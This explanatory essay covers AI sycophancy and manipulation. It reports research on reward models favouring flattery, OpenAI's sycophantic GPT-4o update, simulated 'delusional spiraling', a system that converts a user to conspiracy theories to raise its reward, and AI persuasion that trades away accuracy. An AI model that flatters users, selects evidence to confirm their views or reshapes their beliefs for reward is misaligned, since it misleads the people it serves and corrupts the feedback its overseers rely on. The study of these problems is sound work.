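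| Reply | Average rating | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's often closed, so take the valley" | 8 | 30 minutes |
| "It's closed on only 5% of days" | 0.17 × 9 + 0.83 × 3 = 4.0 | 28.5 minutes |

The correction saves the driver time but gets half the rating. It would get the higher rating only if it convinced him more than 83% of the time. Asking for the rating a month later would not help much, because a driver who is told he is right keeps taking the valley road and never learns that he is wrong.

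A reward model with no term for the driver's belief records that he prefers the first reply. He understands the reply and is wrong only about the bridge, whereas the rater who overestimated the robot hand was wrong about what the machine had done. Researchers call a system's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them sycophancy.

### How sycophantic current systems are

The early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

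In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". We would expect this from the example of the driver's ratings, but OpenAI had changed several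 things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, qualify the claim that people reward flattery. They point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic, so they judged whether each user's claim was valid before they judged the reply. They then examined three sets of human preference data. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

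| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People preferred agreement on average, but only slightly, and often when the user was right. A model could still learn from such data that agreement is generally rewarded, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on it to test this. The differences between the datasets suggest that developers can reduce the problem by changing whom they ask for feedback and how they ask.

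AI judges can introduce the same pressure. In a second experiment, a language model wrote scoring guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one small model on each guide and another on an opposite version of it. The models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to cause trouble, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

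They also tested 14 existing models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on messages designed to invite agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised this rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The models also agreed more often with people who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2%) than with people who seemed open to it (14.0%), so they may be least likely to correct the people who most need it.

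The users in this test were synthetic, so the figures do not show how often sycophancy occurs in real conversations. The measure also does not penalise a model for contradicting someone who is right, so a model that contradicted everyone would score 0%. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports results for newer models from Anthropic's own automated audit, which scores sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77. These low scores, and the near-zero rate of the best model in the synthetic-user test, suggest that training on human feedback does not make severe sycophancy inevitable.

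### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why even a careful person may not see through flattery. Suppose someone guesses a rule and asks a chatbot for more examples. If the chatbot chooses examples that fit the guess, each one looks like confirmation. A person who assumes the examples are a fair sample, and applies Bayes' theorem correctly, will grow more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

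Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this process over conversations of 100 rounds. The user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, choosing each as often as she currently believes it.
2. The chatbot receives two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
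3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it reports one of the facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' theorem, on the assumption that the chatbot always reports facts at random.

Each reported fact changes her odds by a factor of 1.5. If she hears 12 more facts for the false claim than for the true one, her belief in it rises from 50% to over 99%, the level that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic 10% of the time (π = 10%) measurably increased the risk. A sycophantic chatbot strengthens whatever belief she expresses, without favoring any particular claim, and her stronger belief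 makes her more likely to express it again.

Banning false statements reduces the risk but does not remove it. When she voices the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A sycophantic chatbot that tells only the truth can therefore support it 64% of the time, while an impartial one would do so 40% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often it is. She was misled much less often, but a chatbot that was sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Above 50%, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting it. Some of the risk remained when the researchers also barred the chatbot from making false statements. Selected truths misled her more often than invented claims did, probably because selection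 is harder to detect.

The simulated user hears about the world only from the chatbot, whereas real people can look elsewhere. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) concludes that its evidence "should assuage such worries" about AI as a personal source of confirmation. The simulation still shows that careful reasoning is not enough to protect a user who is wrong about how the chatbot selects its evidence.

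### Changing the person to fit the objective

A flattering system leaves a false belief in place, but a system can also score well by creating one. Suppose a navigation system earns a point whenever the driver thinks he took the better road. It could work out the better road every morning, or it could convince him once that the valley road is always better and earn a point every day afterward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person's reward function, R_θ, depends on θ. The transition rule becomes

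T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so the machine's action a can change both the world and the person who judges the result.

In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values seeing them at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing them at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that shows them at every step and adds up Bob's reactions gets a total after n steps of

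−100 + 100 · (n − 1)

Converting him gives the same total as leaving him alone after two steps, and a higher total from the third. A system that maximises this total and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks maximise a similar total.

Planning over a shorter period would protect Bob, but it can create other problems. Clickbait, for example, gets a site more clicks today but loses its users' trust later. Only a system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait.

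The designer could instead change whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this, including these five:

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does with Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he began as a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one |
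| That of one version of Bob whom the designer considers right | Depends on the designer |
| That of every version Bob could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Nothing |

Informed preference belongs in the fourth row, since it gives authority to the version of a person who knows the facts. Carroll and colleagues place both Yudkowsky's proposal and the work of Evans and colleagues there. Choosing one version does not always settle what a system should do. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his ambition would make him unhappy.

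The third rule would protect the driver's false belief, because every trip over the bridge is a mistake by his present estimate. The fifth rule, the strictest, would allow some corrections. Suppose the mistaken driver and his corrected self each judge a plan by their own estimate of closures. If the system states the closure rate and then follows his choice, the mistaken driver expects an average of 31 + 15q minutes, where q is the probability that he believes the system. He would prefer the 30-minute valley road, so this plan fails. If the system instead shows him a live picture of the bridge, he expects 18 minutes and his corrected self expects 12. Both prefer this to the valley road, so the plan passes.

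Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. A patient might dread exercise at first and value it later, just as Bob came to value conspiracy theories. The mathematics alone therefore cannot be used to tell a good influence from a bad one. All eight rules either allow some undesirable influence or restrict the system so much that it often does nothing. Carroll and colleagues still hope for acceptable compromises, because people help one another without a complete theory of whose judgement should count.

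### How well AI systems persuade

An incentive to change someone's mind matters more if the system is good at it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how well language models persuade people in experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model that argued for the position, and rated it again. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

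The more persuasive methods also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on giving information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, but 29.7% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0% across all settings.

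The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate by 4.9 points and had no clear effect on persuasion. Inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of making as many claims as possible, and developers may be able to reduce it without making a system less persuasive.

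A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people. It is a revised version of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which first appeared in June 2026. Participants discussed policy questions in writing without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on a 100-point scale |
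|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against AI slowed to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI systems won by supplying more material. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI system normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and an AI system raised about three times as much from them as professional canvassers did.

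The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so a system that people can easily ignore may have much less influence.

### Telling correction from manipulation

One definition of manipulation is changing what people believe or want in a way that bypasses their ability to judge the reasons. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers still debate which changes to a person's values are legitimate. For beliefs, four signs of honest correction seem promising, though each has a hard case: the method would fail to persuade if the claim were false, the person can check the reasons, the person can refuse the correction, and the system gains nothing from the particular answer.

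The live picture of the bridge has the first mark, because it would show a closed bridge if the bridge were closed. An ordinary explanation may not have it. In the 2026 study, participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05), and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A fluent explanation of a false closure rate might therefore work as well as a true one, even if the system giving it is honest. One answer is to apply the test to the whole process, including how the system chooses what to argue. If it argues for 5% only because the records show 5%, it would have argued for something else had the records been different. But the driver usually can't see how the system made that choice.

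Being able to check the system's reasons would protect the driver from an invented figure, but not from the truthful sycophant in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, whose statements would all pass. A system could show him 20 genuine photographs of closures over several years and convince him that the bridge is usually closed. He needs to be able to check how the system chose its evidence as well as whether the evidence is true. He also needs time, because few people could check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation.

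Bob has the right to refuse, since he can switch the system off at any moment. But once it has converted him he no longer wants to, so his continued use is poor evidence that he consented. A better test is whether he agreed before his views began to change, knowing what the system was likely to do to them. Even this test would exclude some honest corrections, such as a smoke alarm's warning, which people have no chance to decline but which does not manipulate them.

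The fourth mark, an interest in the answer, has exceptions in both directions. A toll bridge operator earns money by truthfully telling the driver that the bridge is rarely closed. A system with no stake in the bridge might lie to him for his own good by claiming that the bridge never closes. An interest in the answer is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim manipulative. A navigation system that aims to save the driver time also gains, by its own measure, when he changes his mind. A designer could instead reward it for making the driver's beliefs more accurate, whichever way they have to change, but would then need a source of truth independent of the system.

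No single mark is sufficient, and an honest correction can lack one or more of them, but they are more useful in combination. The live picture has the first three, and the driver could accept it even from the toll operator if he trusted the camera. A long, fast argument from a system trained on approval may have only the right to refuse.

### When the system doing the correcting is wrong

AI systems can persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to give them up, according to other work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

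A rough calculation shows how much more persuasive a system could need to be to make up for lower accuracy. When the system tells the driver a closure rate that is right with probability p, and he believes it with probability q, he saves 15q · (2p − 1) minutes on average, before counting the minute it takes to tell him. If p falls from 78% to 62%, as the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims did, the saving falls from 8.4q minutes to 3.6q, so the system would have to be 2.3 times as persuasive to save him the same amount of time. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction to supply information made models only 27% more persuasive on average. The comparison is loose, because the accuracy figures describe single claims about politics, and a conclusion can be right even if some of the claims behind it are wrong. But it suggests that a system meant to correct people should give up some persuasive power if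 that makes it more accurate.

A mistaken system can also damage the evidence it learns from. Suppose its records are wrong and it convinces another driver, who used to cross the bridge every day, that the bridge is closed 35% of the time. She starts asking for the valley road. The system may treat her requests as independent support for its figure or as a sign that she likes the scenery, although she is only acting on what it told her. She also stops crossing the bridge, so she no longer sees that it is open. If the system tells every driver the same thing, few will still cross the bridge and notice the error.

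Because experience rarely corrects exaggerated fears, a system should be especially careful about persuading people that something is dangerous or useless. It should also keep a separate record of what people believed and chose before it advised them, since their later choices may only reflect the system's mistakes.
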